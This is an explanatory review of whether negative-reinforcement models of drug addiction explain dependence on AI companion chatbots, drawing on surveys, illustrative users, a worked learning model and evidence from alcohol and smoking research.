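# Relief-driven dependence on AI companions and the negative-reinforcement account of addiction

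## What are AI companions, and what is negative reinforcement?

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for company, intimacy or emotional support. People who rely on one often say they open it when they feel lonely, anxious or low, and feel somewhat better afterwards. When relief like this makes someone more likely to repeat the behaviour that brought it, psychologists call the process negative reinforcement. Some theories of addiction use it to explain why a drug habit becomes so hard to break. The words "companion", "negative" and "dependence" all have more than one meaning in this literature, so they need to be defined before asking whether those theories fit AI companions.

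### Which chatbots count

Some companies build chatbots for companionship. Replika, launched in 2017, gives the user a virtual character to shape and talk to. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites a company figure of more than 40 million Replika users in 2025. Users can choose the type of relationship, paying for options such as "partner" and "spouse", and write a backstory that serves as the character's memories, according to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*, a reprint of a 2025 article from *Nature*. Character.AI instead offers a catalogue of ready-made characters.

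General assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini are the other sort. Their makers sell them for questions and office work, but some people also talk to them about personal problems such as a divorce. Definitions differ on whether this use counts as AI companionship. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term "AI companions" for chatbots "designed to engage emotionally with users", while *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) uses "AI companionship" to cover personal advice, emotional support and role-play. The broader definition is more practical, because most of the behaviour seems to happen on general assistants. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Rainie and Husser (2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans who use AI for social or emotional purposes. In the previous six months, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI, and only 1% named Character.AI as the chatbot they used most.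 The screening question gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot as examples, which may have tilted the sample towards assistants, but probably not enough to explain so wide a gap.

Estimates of how many people do this depend heavily on the question asked. Rainie and Husser put companion users at 27% of American adults who use the internet, but they counted anyone who had used AI for at least one of seven purposes, including entertainment, which two thirds of the group reported. Only 20% of companion users had turned to AI when lonely, and 32% had discussed their feelings with it, which is about 5% and 9% of adult internet users. These shares also depend on the wording. In the same survey, 38% of companion users agreed that they sometimes chat with AI "just to feel less alone", nearly twice the share who had selected loneliness on the earlier list.

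AI companionship looks more common among young people. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported in November that 33% of them had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. The companion users were lonelier than the rest. Gallup's researchers said they could not tell whether loneliness had led these young people to AI, AI had affected their social lives, or something else explained both. About 93% of the whole sample had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of the companion users must have had one too.

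Counting messages instead of people gives a much smaller figure. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. Both figures can be right, because many people occasionally talk about a bad day with a chatbot they otherwise use for tasks like spreadsheets, while far fewer do so most nights. A theory of dependence is concerned with these frequent users, but general surveys tend to include few of them.

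### Reinforcement, punishment and relief

Reinforcement is the process by which the result of a behaviour makes that behaviour more likely in future. "Positive" means that the result adds something and "negative" means that it takes something away; the terms don't mean good and bad. If someone tries a new bakery, gets an excellent bun and goes back the next week, that is positive reinforcement, because the behaviour brought something pleasant. Negative reinforcement occurs when someone takes a tablet for a headache, the pain lifts, and they take a tablet sooner at the next headache, because the behaviour removed something unpleasant.

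Punishment makes a behaviour less frequent, as when a driver gets a speeding fine and slows down on that road from then on. In everyday speech people often call this "negative reinforcement", but the technical term means nearly the opposite, a process that makes a behaviour more frequent.

Relief from an activity doesn't always make people return to it, so relief alone doesn't establish negative reinforcement. Rainie and Husser found that 51% of companion users agreed that talking to AI helps them feel better when stressed or upset. This is self-reported evidence of relief, but negative reinforcement would also require that the relief brings users back the next time they are upset.

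Learning from relief is not unhealthy. People learn this way to carry an umbrella, or to call their sister after a bad day at work. Gallup's young respondents also seek relief from loneliness in other ways. Six in ten said they often or always scroll through online content when lonely, and those who did found it about as helpful as others found seeing people in person.

People can learn two habits from relief, escape and avoidance. Escape means ending distress that has already begun, such as by messaging a companion during a panic at midnight. Someone who opens the companion at nine every evening to keep from feeling lonely in an empty flat is practising avoidance, which prevents the distress from starting.

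Avoidance is much harder to study than escape because, when it works, the distress never occurs. A researcher who asked this second person about their mood at 8:55 p.m. would record someone calm opening an app. Avoidance also tends to sustain itself, because someone who always opens the app before the distress starts doesn't learn that the evening might have been bearable without it.

### One evening, two users

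Joan, an invented user, lives alone. One Tuesday night a friend texts to cancel their weekend plans. The flat is quiet, her chest tightens, and she starts going over what she might have done wrong. She tells her AI companion, which replies within seconds with sympathy and a question about the friend. She answers, it asks another, and after about ten minutes the tightness has eased, though nothing has changed with the friend. She stays on the app for forty minutes in all, then goes to bed. On Thursday the flat is quiet again, and she opens the app before she has really started brooding.

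This is a small example of the relief loop. Distress prompted her to use the companion, and using it lowered the distress. Because the relief came so soon after she reached for the phone, she was more likely to reach for it again on Thursday. By then, escape had also begun to turn into avoidance.

Real users describe evenings like Joan's. Many of those in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) said they turned to a chatbot when they felt vulnerable or isolated, often because their existing support seemed insufficient. Joan's companion is available even when her friends are asleep or busy. Linnea Laestadius, a public-health researcher, studied nearly 600 forum posts by Replika users. She told *Nature*, in an article reprinted by *Scientific American*, that being able to have one's feelings validated at any hour carries "an incredible risk of dependency".

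Pete has the same app and opens it at the same time on the same Tuesday, but he has had a decent day. He and one of the characters have been writing a detective story together for a week, and he wants to know who poisoned the vicar. He plays for forty minutes, laughs a couple of times, and goes to bed, then opens the app again on Thursday.

Joan and Pete look the same in the company's usage statistics. The text of their chats would differ, but it is an unreliable guide, since some people complain for fun and others role-play because they are miserable. A better way to tell them apart is to ask what would have kept each of them off the app. If Joan's friend had rung back to rearrange, she would probably have left the phone alone, whereas Pete would have wanted his murder role-play anyway. If the conversation had been dull, Pete would have found something else to do, but Joan might well have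 put up with it as long as it soothed her.

Most real people are some mixture. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026), the illustrated report on Rainie and Husser's survey, quotes a respondent who wrote, "I just enjoy having 'someone' to chat with when I'm bored". That sounds like Pete, but the respondent's next sentence was "I have no friends."

Pete is not unusual. When researchers at the MIT Media Lab surveyed 404 regular users of AI companions, people most often gave enjoyment and curiosity as their reasons for continuing. 12% said they had been drawn to the apps to cope with loneliness, and 14% used them to discuss personal issues and mental health. 15% logged on every day. People may under-report loneliness because it is awkward to admit, but these numbers make it hard to assume that relief drives companion use in general. The relief loop, if it matters,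 probably affects a minority of users.

Some evidence suggests that the difference between Joan and Pete has consequences. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) followed 114 adults who had taken part in a five-week experiment on social and emotional AI use. At the end of the experiment, they measured four motives for using AI: escape from stress or problems, social contact, entertainment, and getting things done. A year later, they measured problematic use, meaning use that is hard to regulate and interferes with the rest of a person's life. What people used AI for, particularly whether they used it to manage feelings and work through difficulties, accounted for much more of the link between motive and later problematic use than how often they used it.

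That loosely fits the idea that Joan is at more risk than Pete. But all four motives predicted later problems, including entertainment and the purely practical one, so this evidence suggests that Pete is at some risk too. Emotional use accounted for almost all of the link for people with practical motives, which suggests that some who start using AI for help with a cover letter continue for other reasons. The result is partly circular, because the questionnaire that Suh and colleagues adapted counts turning to the chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety as a symptom. People who use AI to manage their feelings will therefore score higher almost by definition. The sample was also small, at 114 people, and unusual, because more than half had earlier spent five weeks talking to an AI about their feelings on the experimenters' instructions.

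### Dependence, problematic use and addiction

Writers on chatbots use "dependence", "problematic use" and "addiction" loosely, sometimes within one paper. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026), a review by a psychiatrist, defines each one separately. Dependence is psychological reliance, in which a person uses the chatbot often and feels a need for it but doesn't necessarily lose control or come to harm. Problematic use causes distress or interferes with daily life. Addiction is more severe and persistent, and its core signs are loss of control, tolerance (needing more to get the same effect), withdrawal (distress on stopping) and continued use despite harm.

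Vasiliu then arranges the three in a pyramid, with problematic use at the bottom, dependence above it and addiction at the top, each level containing the one below. This fits poorly with his own definitions, since a person can depend on a chatbot without being harmed. It seems better to treat dependence and problematic use as separate but often overlapping. One respondent to the Elon survey, isolated by poor health, wrote that they "rely on AI to fulfill my social needs". This person is dependent on AI, and that may be the best arrangement available to them. If Pete stayed up until three every night for two weeks with his detective story and kept missing work, his use would be problematic, but he might still stop without distress once the story was finished.

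Neither of the two main diagnostic manuals recognises any disorder of chatbot use. DSM-5-TR, the American Psychiatric Association's manual, recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction, meaning an addiction without a drug, and lists internet gaming disorder as a condition that needs more research. ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification, recognises both gambling disorder and gaming disorder. A disorder of chatbot use may still exist without a diagnosis, and gaming disorder is itself a recent addition. But without a diagnosis, there is no agreed threshold for chatbot "addiction", so published rates depend on the questionnaire each team chose. One survey that Vasiliu reviews classed about a third of 248 Zimbabwean undergraduates as showing addictive patterns, which would be a very high rate for gambling.

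The neuroscientist George Koob gives a stricter account of drug addiction. In *The dark side of emotion* (2015), he defines it by a compulsion to seek and take the drug, loss of control over how much one takes, and a negative emotional state, such as anxiety or irritability, when one can't get it. He names positive and negative reinforcement as the two main drivers of addiction and describes a cycle that gets worse over time.

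Joan's week shows no sign of that worsening. She felt bad, talked to a chatbot, felt better and did it again two days later, and she could go on like that for years with little harm. The addiction models predict instead that the relief will shrink, that she will use the companion more to make up for it, that she will feel worse between conversations than she did before she started, and that if she lost the companion, only going back to it would relieve her distress. Does reliance on companions follow this course, or does it merely include relief, as reliance on a good friend does?

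## How do negative-reinforcement models explain addiction?

Researchers have proposed four main models of how relief from a drug could lead to addiction. In the self-medication hypothesis, the distress comes first and the person takes the drug to relieve it. In the other three, the drug eventually causes distress itself, which gives the user a new reason to take it.

### Self-medication

The psychiatrist Edward Khantzian spent decades treating people addicted to heroin and cocaine. In *The Self-Medication Hypothesis of Addictive Disorders* (Khantzian, 1987; first published as a journal article in 1985), he argued that painful feelings come before addiction and make people vulnerable to it. In his account, people try several drugs and settle on the one that eases the feeling that troubles them most. He thought heroin appealed to people who struggle with rage, because opiates calm it, and cocaine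 to people with depression or hyperactivity. One patient, a 29-year-old former prisoner with a history of knife attacks, told him that alcohol and stimulants set off his violence while opiates controlled it. The patient knew he had to avoid opiates because he liked them so much.

The self-medication hypothesis tries to explain why only 10% to 20% of people who use addictive drugs become addicted, a figure Khantzian gives in Psychiatric Times' *The Theory of Self-Medication and Addiction*. Exposure to the drug can't be the whole explanation. He thinks the people who become addicted are mostly seeking relief from a persistent bad mood rather than euphoria. His 1997 update, *The self-medication hypothesis of substance use disorders*, describes them as either overwhelmed by painful feelings or seemingly cut off from them, and as having trouble with self-esteem, relationships and looking after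 themselves. By this reasoning, Joan's risk depends less on the app than on how well she copes with a quiet evening without it.

Khantzian relied mainly on clinical histories, including those of more than 200 people addicted to opiates. These are weak evidence about causes, since people with psychiatric problems are more likely to see a psychiatrist, and years of heroin use can make anyone miserable. Studies that follow people over time are more informative. *Co-Occurring Alcohol Use Disorder and Anxiety* (Anker and Kushner, 2019) describes results from a survey of about 43,000 Americans. People with anxiety disorders who drank to cope had five times the risk of developing alcohol dependence within three years, while those who didn't drink to cope had virtually the same risk as people with no anxiety disorder. The added risk seems to come from using alcohol to relieve anxiety rather than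 from anxiety alone, as negative reinforcement would predict.

Treatment trials fit this account less well. If people drink because they are anxious, treating the anxiety should reduce the drinking. Anker and Kushner describe a trial in which the drug paroxetine reduced social anxiety in people with alcohol use disorder but not the severity of their drinking. A meta-analysis of 15 trials similarly found that adding treatment for anxiety or depression to standard alcohol treatment improved mood but didn't meaningfully improve the drinking. Perhaps self-medication was never the main cause, or perhaps it started the habit but something else was sustaining it by the time these people reached treatment.

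### Opponent processes

One candidate is the brain's own reaction to pleasure. Solomon and Corbit (1974), in *An Opponent-Process Theory of Motivation*, proposed that the nervous system automatically damps strong feelings, pleasant or unpleasant. They call the direct response to a stimulus the a-process. It starts fast and stops soon after the stimulus does. It also sets off a b-process, which feels like the opposite and is slow to start, build and fade. At any moment, the person feels the difference between the two, a − b.

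Just after each of the first few doses of an opiate, *a* is large and *b* has barely begun, so the user feels a rush. As *b* builds, the rush settles into a milder euphoria. When the drug wears off, *a* drops to nothing but *b* lingers, and the user feels bad for a while before returning to normal.

With repetition, the a-process stays about the same, but the b-process starts sooner, gets stronger and lasts longer. The same dose therefore brings less pleasure and a worse aftermath, until an experienced user takes the drug mainly to feel normal. A bigger dose can push a − b above zero again, which is why tolerance leads to higher doses. But the bigger dose also strengthens the b-process, which makes the next aftermath worse.

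Solomon and Corbit list four things that all drug addictions have in common: the aftermath lasts a long time, it is intensely unpleasant, taking the drug removes it at once, and the user learns to take the drug for that purpose. When the aftermath fades quickly, no lasting cycle forms. They describe a laboratory dog that gets a single M&M and then stares tensely at the experimenter's hand. After 15 to 30 seconds, the craving ends without a second M&M and the dog walks off.

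Timing also affects whether the b-process grows. In *The Opponent-Process Theory of Acquired Motivation*, Solomon (1980) describes an experiment in which his colleague Starr gave three groups of newly hatched ducklings twelve half-minute visits with a moving stand-in for their mother. When the visits were one minute apart, the ducklings cried more after each separation, until they were crying for about three quarters of the minute that followed. With two-minute gaps the crying increased less, and with five-minute gaps it didn't increase. Solomon inferred that the b-process grows only when the next exposure arrives before the effects of the last one have worn off.

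A fourth group of ducklings spent all six minutes with the stand-in mother in one stretch, and cried as much at their first separation as the one-minute group did after twelve. This suggests that the ducklings had not simply learned that crying brings her back. Starr also found that when ducklings had been apart from the stand-in for several days and stopped crying, their distress built up again in fewer visits than the first time. Solomon compares this to the ex-drinker for whom one drink may be disastrous.

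If AI companions worked the same way, ten short chats spread through the day could create more dependence than one long chat at the weekend, and someone who had given up for a month could relapse quickly. But it's unclear whether they do. The theory starts with a pleasure, whereas Joan starts with distress. For her, the comfort of the conversation would be the a-process, and the b-process would be some extra flatness or loneliness after she closes the app. The theory can't predict whether this happens, because Solomon and Corbit acknowledge that some pleasures seem to have no opponent process, suggesting marijuana as a possible example, and give no rule for identifying them in advance.

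They also apply the idea so widely that it covers long-term couples, whom they consider addicted to each other because ecstasy has faded into contentment and separation now brings grief. If that is all addiction means, Joan could be addicted to her companion in the same sense that she is addicted to her sister, and it would be hard to see why that should worry anyone.

### Withdrawal as a bad mood

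In *Addiction Motivation Reformulated* (2004), Timothy Baker and colleagues proposed that the main motive for addictive drug use is to escape negative affect, which their affective processing model puts at the core of withdrawal. Many researchers had come to doubt that withdrawal keeps people on drugs, because its severity didn't seem to predict who would relapse. Baker and colleagues replied that these researchers had been looking at the wrong symptoms.

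In *Pharmacologic and Behavioral Withdrawal From Addictive Drugs*, Baker, Japuntich and colleagues point out that the physical symptoms of withdrawal differ from drug to drug. Alcohol withdrawal brings tremors and sometimes convulsions, while opiate withdrawal brings gooseflesh and diarrhoea. If withdrawal drives people back to all these drugs, the cause is probably the symptoms they share, which are bad mood and craving. When researchers closely tracked mood and craving in people giving up smoking, high and lasting levels of these two symptoms strongly predicted relapse.

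The 2004 model also describes how the motive can become invisible to the user. A smoker goes through the same sequence thousands of times, in which nicotine falls, discomfort begins and a cigarette ends it. Eventually they learn to respond to the earliest bodily signs of discomfort, before these amount to a feeling they could name. They light up and honestly say they just fancied one. If they can't smoke, or if an argument upsets them, the distress grows until they notice it. By then it has begun to narrow their choices. Their attention goes to the thing that has worked fastest in the past, and their reasons for giving up lose some of their force. (The psychologist Lee Hogarth disputes the automatic part, arguing that distressed users choose the drug on purpose because they expect it to help.)

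This would make the relief loop hard to detect by asking people why they use a companion. Someone who says they open it out of boredom may be right, or may be heading off a feeling they no longer notice.

AI companions contain no drug, so it matters whether withdrawal can occur without one. Baker, Japuntich and colleagues argue that people who quit a drug lose both the drug and a well-practised way of coping, and they call the second loss behavioural withdrawal. Injections of salt water reduce heroin withdrawal, and nicotine-free cigarettes reduce nicotine withdrawal, so the routine itself must provide some of the relief. Replacing the drug without the routine, as a nicotine patch does, relieves withdrawal only partly, even at very high doses. Hospital patients who receive opiates without ever injecting themselves tend not to develop intense withdrawal or addiction.

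On this view, the distress returns whenever something upsetting happens and the person's usual response isn't available, until they learn another response. That could easily apply to someone who has turned to a chatbot every bad evening for a year. Addicted people often tell researchers that giving up a drug is like losing a dear friend, and for the user of a companion this would be almost literally true. But the salt-water injection soothes only because hundreds of earlier injections contained heroin. These experiments show that a routine can acquire some of a drug's power, but not whether a routine that never involved a drug could acquire as much.

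### A baseline that shifts

In his model of addiction, George Koob looks for the brain mechanisms behind the opponent process. *Addiction is a Reward Deficit and Stress Surfeit Disorder* (Koob, 2013) divides addiction into three stages that feed into one another and intensify. People take the drug (binge and intoxication), feel bad as it wears off (withdrawal and negative affect), and then become absorbed in getting more (preoccupation and anticipation). Early on, they take it mostly because it feels good, but as the cycle repeats, they increasingly take it to relieve the bad feelings.

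In Solomon and Corbit's theory, the b-process eventually fades and the person returns to normal. Koob adds that frequent users take the next dose before it fades, so each round starts from a slightly lower mood than the last. After enough rounds, the brain settles at a lower baseline. Koob calls this allostasis, meaning that the body stays stable by moving its set point. A user who started at neutral and took the drug to feel good is now well below neutral and needs the drug to get back to it. Some of the shift may persist long after they stop.

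He attributes the shift to two changes in the brain. The reward system becomes less responsive, and the stress system becomes more active, partly through a signalling molecule called corticotropin-releasing factor (CRF). Researchers measure the first change by letting animals work for small electrical pulses to the reward system and finding the weakest current they will work for. Animals in withdrawal from cocaine, amphetamine, opioids, cannabis, nicotine or alcohol need a stronger current than before, sometimes for as long as a week. The evidence for the second change is that drugs that block CRF reduce anxiety-like behaviour during withdrawal, and also reduce compulsive-like drug taking in animals that have had long access.

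This is good evidence that drugs can create the distress they then relieve, though it doesn't show how much of addiction that distress explains. According to a rival theory, incentive sensitisation, the drive to seek a drug can grow without any increase in distress. Koob's evidence also doesn't transfer easily to chatbots, because these drugs alter brain chemistry directly, while a conversation alters it only as other experiences do. If companion use lowers someone's baseline, it may be more likely to do so by changing their life, for example if they stop seeing friends.

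### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic shows which parts of these models produce escalation. The numbers are purely illustrative. Models of learning often give each action a stored value, which determines how likely the person is to choose it again, as Metin and Sengor (2012), in *From Occasional Choices to Inevitable Musts*, explain in connection with smoking. Let V be the relief that Joan has learned to expect from opening the app when she is upset, in points on a ten-point scale of distress. After each session she updates it:

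V(new) = V + 0.3 × (relief − V)

The term in brackets is the gap between the relief she got and the relief she expected, and each session closes 30% of that gap. If V starts at 0 and every session lowers her distress by 4 points, V is 1.2 after one session, 2.04 after two, 2.63 after three and 3.04 after four. It reaches 3.89 by the tenth and never goes above 4.

Joan now has a firm habit and will probably reach for the app whenever she's upset. But nothing in the calculation makes her upset more often or in need of longer sessions. If each session brings the same relief, negative reinforcement produces a stable habit that could last for decades. The same calculation applies to someone who takes a tablet for a headache or rings a friend after a bad day.

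Now suppose the relief shrinks and Joan feels worse between sessions. She wants to get her distress down to 2 before bed.

| | Distress on opening the app | Relief per half-hour | Half-hours needed to reach 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Relief shrinks | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Distress grows | 8 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Both | 8 | 2 | 3 |

Either change makes her use the app for longer, and their effects multiply. In the last row, she needs ninety minutes to reach the state she used to reach in thirty. She also gets 6 points of relief over the evening instead of 4, so she could truthfully tell a researcher that the app helps her more than ever.

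However, the learning rule also implies that tolerance by itself should weaken the habit and give people a reason to stop, because each session brings less relief. If V is 3.04 and the next session brings only 2 points of relief, V falls to 2.73, then to 2.51 after another such session. If calling her sister reliably brings Joan 3 points of relief, Joan should start calling her instead.

For Joan to escalate instead, something else has to keep her using the app. One possibility is that using it makes her evenings worse, so she always has more distress to relieve. Suppose each half-hour of use adds half a point to the next evening's distress. That hardly matters while a half-hour removes 4 points. But if a half-hour comes to remove only half a point, each session adds as much distress to the next evening as it relieves tonight, and no amount of use will keep her distress down.

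The other possibility is that the alternatives disappear or stop helping. Joan may have stopped ringing her sister, who has got used to not hearing from her, or she may still ring but find that it no longer helps much. Metin and Sengor describe a similar effect in a mathematical model of drug use, where long use raises the level against which the brain measures rewards, so ordinary pleasures become less rewarding.

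Relief leads to addiction only if the behaviour also worsens its own trigger or crowds out other sources of relief. Whether a product does either can depend on how people use it. An occasional headache tablet is harmless for most people, but those who take painkillers on too many days each month can develop headaches caused by the tablets, which they then treat with more tablets. A friend who is glad to talk on a bad night and also invites Joan to lunch with other people probably gives her more sources of relief.

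### Five links to test

If reliance on AI companions follows the full negative-reinforcement pattern, it should show five links: trigger, relief, learning, escalation and withdrawal. Someone who calls a friend whenever they feel low would show the first three, so evidence for those can't distinguish addiction from ordinary comfort. Evidence of escalation and withdrawal is more useful for telling the two apart.

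In the negative-reinforcement model, distress comes before use. Experience sampling, which asks people about their mood and behaviour several times a day, could test this. Finding that the same person opens the companion more often after their mood drops than at other times would support this claim, while finding that they open it equally often in every mood would count against it. The test works better on new users, because established users may open the companion to prevent distress they don't yet feel.

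The model also predicts that use lowers distress. A fall in distress after a session is only weak evidence of relief, since people tend to open the app when they feel worst and most bad moods pass anyway. Randomly assigning upset people to a companion or some other activity would give better evidence. If both groups recovered equally fast, the companion would have no special effect, but people might still believe it had helped, and that belief could be enough to bring them back. Anker and Kushner note that the combined results of dozens of laboratory studies on whether alcohol reduces tension were judged "negative, equivocal, and contradictory", yet plenty of people drink to relax.

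The learning link requires that relief make later use in distress more likely. Users whose first sessions soothed them most should return soonest when they are next upset, and the difference should be smaller when they are cheerful. Returning just as readily after sessions that hadn't helped would count against the link. Researchers should test this link, too, early in use. In the worked example, the first session raises V by 1.2 points and the eleventh by about 0.03, so a study of established users could easily miss learning that took place months before.

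Rising hours alone don't show escalation, since Pete's hours also rise whenever his detective story gets good. Under the models, use should rise because each session brings less relief or because distress between sessions has grown, so a study has to measure relief or distress as well as time spent. Use that levels off after the first few weeks would look more like the stable habit in the first half of the example. Use that keeps rising while the person feels better between sessions would also count against the link.

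Withdrawal is the easiest link to confuse with other reactions. If Joan lost her companion, she would probably be upset, as she would be at losing any comfort, and the loneliness it had been relieving would return. Both can happen without addiction. The strongest evidence of withdrawal would be distress that rises above its level before she first used the app and eases when she resumes. If she was irritated for a couple of days and then felt much as she had before installing it, that would count against withdrawal. Feeling better than before would count against it even more.

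## How well do these models hold for drugs, gambling and gaming?

If relief doesn't explain drug addiction very well, it is a poor guide to dependence on AI companions. Negative-reinforcement models hold up reasonably well in laboratories, where upsetting people often makes them want a drink or a cigarette more. But in daily life, people seem to drink more on good days than on bad ones.

### Low mood in the laboratory

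In *Depressive statements prime goal-directed alcohol-seeking in individuals who report drinking to cope*, Hogarth and Hardy analysed the choices of 123 young drinkers between two keys, one that earned points towards beer and one that earned points towards chocolate. After learning which key was which, the drinkers read gloomy statements, such as "I don't think things are ever going to get better", or cheerful ones, and pressed a key after each.

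On average, the gloomy statements did not change how often people chose beer. But the more strongly people had said beforehand that they drank to cope with bad feelings, the more the statements increased their choice of beer. People with more symptoms of alcohol use disorder chose beer more often throughout, but the statements affected them no more than they affected others. This doesn't fit well with the idea that drinkers become addicted by growing more sensitive to distress, though few of these participants, whose average age was 21, are likely to have been severely addicted.

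Reading a sad sentence also causes only very mild distress. *The role of stress-reactivity, stress-recovery and risky decision-making* describes a small experiment that used a stronger stressor. Social drinkers did either a stressful social task or a control task. The stressed group's craving rose more than the control group's, and they drank more afterwards.

For smoking, the laboratory evidence includes withdrawal. In *Positive and Negative Affect as Predictors of Urge to Smoke*, Leventhal, Greenberg and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned smokers to go without cigarettes for at least 12 hours or to smoke as usual. The deprived group reported more negative affect and stronger urges. As the models predict, people in worse moods felt a more urgent need to smoke for relief, but mood didn't predict the expectation that a cigarette would be enjoyable. The team excluded 42 people who hadn't followed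 the smoking instructions, which weakens the randomisation. However, the people in the deprived group who smoked anyway tended to be more dependent, so excluding them probably made withdrawal look milder than it was.

### Bad days and good days

*The daily association between affect and alcohol use* (Dora, Piccirillo and colleagues, 2023) pooled raw data from 69 studies in which 12,394 people recorded their moods and drinking, on about 260,000 days in total. People were 5–10% less likely to drink when they felt clearly worse than was usual for them (by one standard deviation), and 16–28% more likely to drink when they felt clearly better.

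The researchers judged the difference in drinking on bad days too small to matter in practice, so the main finding is that a bad day doesn't lead to drinking. This held when they used only moods recorded before the first drink. People who said they drank to cope did drink more overall, but not especially on bad days. Of the 38 co-authors who answered a poll before the analysis, 20 expected a link between bad days and drinking.

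Tovmasyan, Monk and Heim (2022) had instead concluded in *Towards an affect intensity regulation hypothesis* that people drink more on days when they have strong feelings, whether positive or negative. But they combined mostly published results, which different teams had calculated in different ways. Dora and colleagues reanalysed the raw data from each study using one method and included unpublished studies, so their answer deserves more weight.

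Alcohol may be an unusual case. People mostly drink in the evening, at weekends and in company, so someone who is miserable may skip the party and drink less. If other miserable people drink more at home, the two effects could cancel out. An AI companion is available at any hour to someone who is alone, which makes using one more like smoking than social drinking.

Cigarettes should therefore be a better comparison, but the evidence there supports the models only slightly better. Perski, Kwasnicka and colleagues (2023), in *Within‐person associations between psychological and contextual factors and lapse incidence in smokers*, reviewed experience-sampling studies of people trying to quit. Negative feelings raised the odds of a lapse by about 10%, an increase that was statistically significant in a second analysis but not in the main one. Craving raised the odds by 71%. Cues, such as available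 cigarettes or other people smoking, multiplied them by about 4.5, or by 2.7 when some extreme results were excluded. The gap between cues and negative feelings is large, although the figures aren't strictly comparable because a cue is usually either present or absent, while mood varies by degree.

The studies may have missed some of the effect of distress. Prompts were typically four hours apart, but Perski and colleagues note that a lapse can follow within 11 minutes of an intense craving. A smoker could feel fine at a two o'clock prompt, have a row with their boss at four and be smoking ten minutes later, and the last entry before the lapse would record no distress. Most of the analyses also adjusted for other predictors. Where these included craving, the adjustment would hide any effect that distress had on smoking by increasing craving.

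Evidence of relief is also hard to find in daily life. *Efficacy of Coping with Negative Affect via Alcohol Use* describes drinking before and after an exam, when people might be expected to drink to calm down. Before the exam, bad moods didn't predict drinking, and drinking didn't improve them. Afterwards, people drank less when they felt bad, although drinking was associated with feeling better.

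### Does relief matter only in severe addiction?

Defenders of the negative-reinforcement account reply that these studies sampled the wrong people, since in Koob's model relief becomes the main motive only late in addiction. Wycoff and Trull (2026), in *Affective Factors in the Co-Occurrence of Personality Disorders and Substance Use Disorders*, therefore want researchers to recruit severe users and to ask about motives at the moment of drinking instead of once at the start of the study. Dora and colleagues largely accept the criticism about sampling. Only seven of their 69 samples consisted of people in treatment for alcohol or drug use, and they still find it plausible that distress predicts drinking in severe cases.

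Another reply is that distress drives only some people to drink. In *Impulsivity Derived From the Dark Side*, Zorrilla and Koob (2019) emphasise negative urgency, the tendency to act rashly when upset. They cite a study in which daytime anxiety predicted getting drunk later, but only among people with high negative urgency or low positive urgency (the tendency to act rashly in a good mood). Wycoff and Trull report that a bad mood predicted drinking among people with borderline personality disorder who said they drank to cope. Such groups may well exist, but they can't be common among ordinary drinkers, because Dora and colleagues estimated that the link between bad days and drinking was trivially small for more than 99% of their participants.

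Meredith, Baskerville and colleagues (2025) tested the first reply in *Influence of real-world cue exposure and mood states on drinking* by following 50 adults with alcohol use disorder for two weeks. On bad days, participants craved alcohol more but didn't drink more. They drank more when they had seen more kinds of alcohol cue, such as a bar, an advert or their usual drinking companions, and this link was stronger on bad days. The pattern was clearest in people who said they drank because they felt bad when they stopped. So distress may contribute to drinking mainly by making temptation harder to resist. The study was small and exploratory, and participants reported their moods the next morning, when a hangover could have affected how they remembered them.

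These replies work better for Koob's model than for the self-medication hypothesis, in which people turn to a drug for relief from the start. If ordinary drinkers don't drink more when they feel bad, most drinking habits probably don't begin as a way to get relief.

### Wanting without liking

The main rival theory does not use relief to explain addiction. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed incentive sensitisation in 1993 and defend it against its critics in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024). They distinguish wanting, the drive to seek something, from liking, the pleasure of having it. Rats that had lost almost all the dopamine in the brain's reward areas would no longer eat voluntarily, but they still licked their lips when a researcher put something sweet in their mouths. Robinson and Berridge concluded that dopamine produces wanting but not liking.

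In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system more reactive to the drug and to anything associated with it. A cue, such as the sight of a pipe or a familiar street corner, then triggers a burst of wanting. This sensitivity can last for years after the person stops using the drug, whether or not they still enjoy it or feel bad without it.

The theory explains several facts that the withdrawal account does not easily explain. People often relapse months after withdrawal has ended, and cocaine is highly addictive although its withdrawal is fairly mild. Smokers who work as flight attendants typically start to crave a cigarette only near the end of a long flight. If falling nicotine levels were the only cause, their craving should depend on how long ago they last smoked, not on how soon they can smoke again. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder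 came to want alcohol more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

Zorrilla and Koob explain late relapse by arguing that the low mood of withdrawal can persist for months, so someone who relapses months after quitting may still be seeking relief from it. Robinson and Berridge cite a study of cocaine users that found no lasting disturbance of mood over 28 days. This is evidence against Zorrilla and Koob's explanation in the case of cocaine, but it is weak evidence about alcohol or opiates, which cause more severe withdrawal.

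Robinson and Berridge accept that many addicted people take drugs to feel less bad, and they think stress can intensify wanting. Both theories therefore allow distress to come before use, so evidence that distress triggers use is a poor way to choose between them. They differ more clearly over what happens when someone feels fine. If sensitised wanting drives the behaviour, a strong cue should still draw the person back, and relieving their distress shouldn't cure the addiction.

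### Choosing relief on purpose

Lee Hogarth, the psychologist who ran the beer-and-chocolate experiment, agrees with Baker that distress drives addiction but disagrees that it does so automatically. In a 2020 review, he argued that distress raises the value people expect from the drug, much as hunger raises the value of food, and so makes them more likely to choose it deliberately. On this view, habit and compulsion are hardly needed to explain addiction.

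The clearest support comes from an experiment on rats that Hogarth and Hardy describe. Heroin withdrawal made the rats seek heroin more, but only if they had previously taken heroin while in withdrawal. This is good evidence for the learning link, because withdrawal wasn't enough without the experience of relief.

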